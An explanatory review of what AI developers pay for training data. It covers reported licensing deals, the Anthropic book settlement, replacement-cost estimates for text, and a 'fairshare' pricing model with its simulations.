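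*Optimal pricing approaches for data markets in market-operated data exchanges* (Lyu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models exchanges that are moving from quasi-public to commercial operation. One of the researchers works at the Shanghai Data Exchange. The exchange first sets its commission, sellers then set unit prices, and buyers choose quantities. In simulations, accounting for competition between sellers increases trade and benefits both buyers and the exchange. The model describes how an exchange might set prices and includes no prices that anyone has paid.

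### What AI developers have paid

AI developers buy data mostly through private contracts. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 deals and other arrangements between 2020 and 2025, with terms taken from news reports and company filings. The table gives a price per unit where the reported terms are enough to calculate one.

| Data | Seller and buyer | Reported terms | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
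| Non-fiction books | HarperCollins to Microsoft, 2024 | fixed rate, half to the author | $5,000 a title |
| Stock images | Freepik to unnamed AI firms, 2024 | about $6 million for 200 million images | 2 to 4 cents an image |
| Unpublished video | individual creators to OpenAI and Meta, 2025 | about $5 million in total | $1 to $4 a minute |
| Independent music | small labels to European AI music firms, 2024 | fixed rate | €0.30 to €2 a track |
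| Licensed songs | SourceAudio to ElevenLabs and Music.AI, 2025 | $10 million over several years | under $5 a track, if "millions" of tracks means at least two million |
| News archive | News Corp to OpenAI, 2024 | over $250 million over five years | unknown |
| Social media posts | Reddit to Google, 2024 | about $60 million a year | unknown |
| News and recipes | New York Times to Amazon, 2025 | $20 to $25 million a year | unknown |
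| Scientific publications | Wiley to several AI firms, 2024 | $23 million | unknown |
| Stock images and video | Shutterstock to several AI firms, 2021 to 2024 | $25 to $30 million a deal | unknown |
| Patient and genetic records | Tempus, 2024 | $200 million over three years | unknown |

At the video rate, OpenAI and Meta would have bought between 21,000 and 83,000 hours of footage. The lump sums can't be converted this way because nobody has published how many articles, posts or images the buyer received. The sums also pay for more than training data. For example, Amazon can use New York Times articles in its voice assistant's summaries as well as in training. Part of OpenAI's payment to News Corp is credit for OpenAI's own services, which probably costs OpenAI less than its face value.

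A second public figure for books comes from Anthropic's 2025 agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had copied without permission. *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) puts the payout at about $3,100 a title, which implies around 480,000 titles. The money is compensation for past copying, not a licence fee, and the settlement requires Anthropic to delete the copies. AI companies may still train on books they have bought legally, according to *Authors wary of content ownership despite court ruling on Anthropic case* (Veltman, 2026).

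Developers also commission new data, at a price based on the cost of the work. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe an hourly rate for the expert plus a margin for the company that recruits the expert and checks the results. Mercor, which connects AI labs with specialists such as doctors and lawyers, had revenue of about $450 million a year in 2025, but that total covers all its customers and doesn't show what a single worked answer costs. Public estimates of pay for labelling work range from about $1 to $50 an hour, so two datasets with the same number of records can differ fiftyfold in cost.

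### Lump sums and secrecy

Lump sums are common, as one would expect when data can be copied for free. Only five of the 24 arrangements that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list charge purely per unit, and all five involve books, images, music or video, which buyers can count. The largest licences are fixed payments for access to everything the seller has.

Other explanations fit the same facts. A lump sum is easier to negotiate, and it spares the developer from reporting how much data it used. The contracts usually last a few years, whereas the pricing models assume a single sale. Once a developer has trained on an archive, the next contract should in theory be worth only what the new material adds, unless the developer must stop using the old material or needs it again to train its next model.

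Most of the licences are also non-exclusive, and News Corp's is the only one on the list marked as exclusive. In the earlier example of two rivals, the collector earned 7.5 from an exclusive deal and 6 from selling to both. Selling to both would have earned more if each rival had paid more than 3.75. The number of non-exclusive licences therefore suggests that a developer loses little when a competitor trains on the same archive, though none of the contracts includes a direct statement of this.

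Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, see lump-sum payments as a flaw in the market. They argue that someone who has been bought out has no further stake in keeping the data accurate or its consent records in order. They collected 73 public deals and found amounts for only 16, which total $677.3 million. Only six deals share revenue with the people who created the data, and only one of those six has a disclosed amount, $2,500.

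This objection to fixed fees is mainly about who gets the money. A fixed fee can lead to the right quantity of data being bought even if a platform such as Reddit keeps all the money instead of sharing it with the people who wrote the posts. The objection about upkeep is stronger, because after a one-off payment nobody has a reason to correct the data. An annual fee with a right to cancel would solve much of that problem without a royalty.

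The secrecy makes any average misleading. The 16 deals with known amounts are those that a listed company had to report, a journalist uncovered or a seller wanted to publicize, and they are probably larger than most. The number of deals is also uncertain. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas chart 78, while the tracker that The Media Copilot describes listed 99 by September 2026.

### Whether prices follow the buyer's gain

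In the pricing models, accuracy determines what a provider will pay, but none of the published prices is stated in terms of accuracy. Marketplace listings show every visitor the same price, regardless of what data they already have. Public licences don't include how much the developer expected its model to improve.

A rough calculation for books shows how far a real price can be from the simple model. Suppose a book has 70,000 words, or about 93,000 tokens. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put the public text of the internet at around 15 trillion tokens, and report that language models' errors fall as a power law with an exponent between 0.3 and 0.5. Under a power law, the revenue gained from a small increase in data is the fractional increase times the exponent times the revenue that unlimited data would still add. One book increases 15 trillion tokens by about 6 parts in a billion. For the book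 to be worth $5,000, unlimited data would have to add between $1.6 trillion and $2.7 trillion to the developer's revenue, which is more than any company earns in a year.

Microsoft was presumably paying for more than 93,000 average tokens. An edited book may teach a model far more than the same amount of web text, particularly on subjects the web covers badly, but the calculation treats them as equal. The licence also gives the developer permission to use the book, and learning curves don't measure the value of that permission. After the Anthropic settlement, a developer can compare a $5,000 licence with a payout of $3,100 a title plus legal costs and the loss of the copies.

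Neither explanation easily accounts for the flat rate per title. The rate is $5,000 for both a 40,000-word book and a 160,000-word book, so the price per word differs by a factor of four. The rate may be flat only because a single rate is simple for a publisher to offer to hundreds of authors.

The cost of a buyer's alternatives limits what a publisher can charge. Court documents in a US copyright case allege that Apple expanded a project to scan printed books after finding that buying and scanning them cost less than licensing e-books, according to The Bookseller's *Apple accused of scanning physical books for AI training in US*. If courts continue to allow training on purchased copies, a developer could buy and scan one copy of a book instead of paying $5,000 for a licence. A publisher would then have to sell something that a scan doesn't provide, such as clean files, books that aren't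 yet in print or protection from a lawsuit.

### What it would cost to pay the writers

Another way to price text is to estimate the cost of producing it again. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel estimate this cost for the training data of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assume that people write 30 words a minute without pausing to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. A million words then costs about $2,140.

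Even at that rate, the text usually costs 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. The ratio is about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. Kandpal and Raffel find that, of ten organizations that train such models, the text costs more than a tenth of annual revenue for eight and more than all of it for three.

The assumptions are deliberately low. Writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 under them, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing. The table compares these costs with the two public prices for books, again assuming 70,000 words a title.

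| Basis | Cost or price per million words |
|---|---|
| Typing at the median minimum wage | $2,100 |
| Anthropic settlement | $44,000 |
| HarperCollins licence | $71,000 |
| Writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | $800,000 |

The HarperCollins rate of $71,000 per million words is about 33 times the cost of typing but less than a tenth of what the encyclopedia cost to write. It may still be enough, since a book also earns money from readers and the publisher can license it to other developers. Ten developers paying that rate would together almost cover the cost of writing an encyclopedia.

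Replacement cost, meaning what it would cost to have equally useful text written, is a poor guide to the price of text that already exists. No buyer should pay more than that, so it sets an upper limit on the price, but it doesn't set a lower limit because the writing is already done. It matters more for text nobody has written yet, because a developer that pays less than the writers' cost gets nothing. Kandpal and Raffel argue about what writers deserve, and their figures are more useful for that than for predicting a market price.

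### The case for paying sellers more

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* that underpaying sellers also hurts buyers. In their model, everyone knows how much each dataset would improve each buyer's language model. A buyer will pay up to the value of that improvement or the money left in its budget, whichever is smaller. The seller sets the price at whichever buyer's limit earns it the most. With one buyer, this "fairshare" price is the highest fixed fee from the earlier bargaining models, capped by the buyer's budget.

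A buyer that can force the price lower saves money at first. But a seller that receives less than the fairshare price may leave the market. If $u$ is the dataset's value in each round, $p$ the price, $p^*$ the fairshare price and $\delta$ the weight the buyer puts on the next round relative to this one, and the seller stays with probability $p/p^*$ each time, the buyer's total gain is

$$\frac{u-p}{1-\delta\,p/p^*}.$$

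Suppose the data is worth 2 in each round, the buyer's budget is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.95. The fairshare price is 1, and paying it brings a total gain of 20. Paying 0.9 saves a tenth of the price but reduces the total gain to 7.6, because the seller soon leaves.

The researchers tested two parts of the argument in simulations. In the first test, buyers bought training examples in mathematics, medicine and physical reasoning for three small language models. Buyers that first scored each example for its likely usefulness generally ended up with better models than buyers that treated all examples as equal or chose at random. Treating examples as equal was cheapest, but it improved the models less. These results support pricing by usefulness, though the largest model had only about a billion parameters.

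In the second test, two buyers and ten sellers traded for 100 rounds under four pricing rules. Sellers left and trade collapsed under every rule except fairshare. The buyer with the larger budget did best under fairshare, while the buyer with the smaller budget lost at first and gained later.

The collapse follows almost directly from the assumptions. A seller that always gets 90 percent of the fairshare price has a 35 percent chance of remaining after ten rounds and a 0.5 percent chance after fifty, and no new sellers replace those who leave. Under the rule meant to represent current practice, sellers get 10 percent of the average gain from their data. That figure is also an assumption, and nobody has measured the real one.

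The proof that buyers should pay the fairshare price also requires the data to be worth more than the buyer can spend. If the budget in the example were 2 or more, the fairshare price would be 2 and the buyer would gain nothing by paying it. The buyer would do better to pay as little as the seller would accept, even if the seller then left. The argument is therefore weakest for the richest AI developers, who are the main buyers.

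There is some sign that sellers are withdrawing. Kandpal and Raffel cite research showing that a growing number of websites ask AI developers' crawlers to stay away. They also cite evidence that crawlers routinely ignore these requests, and a developer that can take the data anyway loses little when the seller withdraws.
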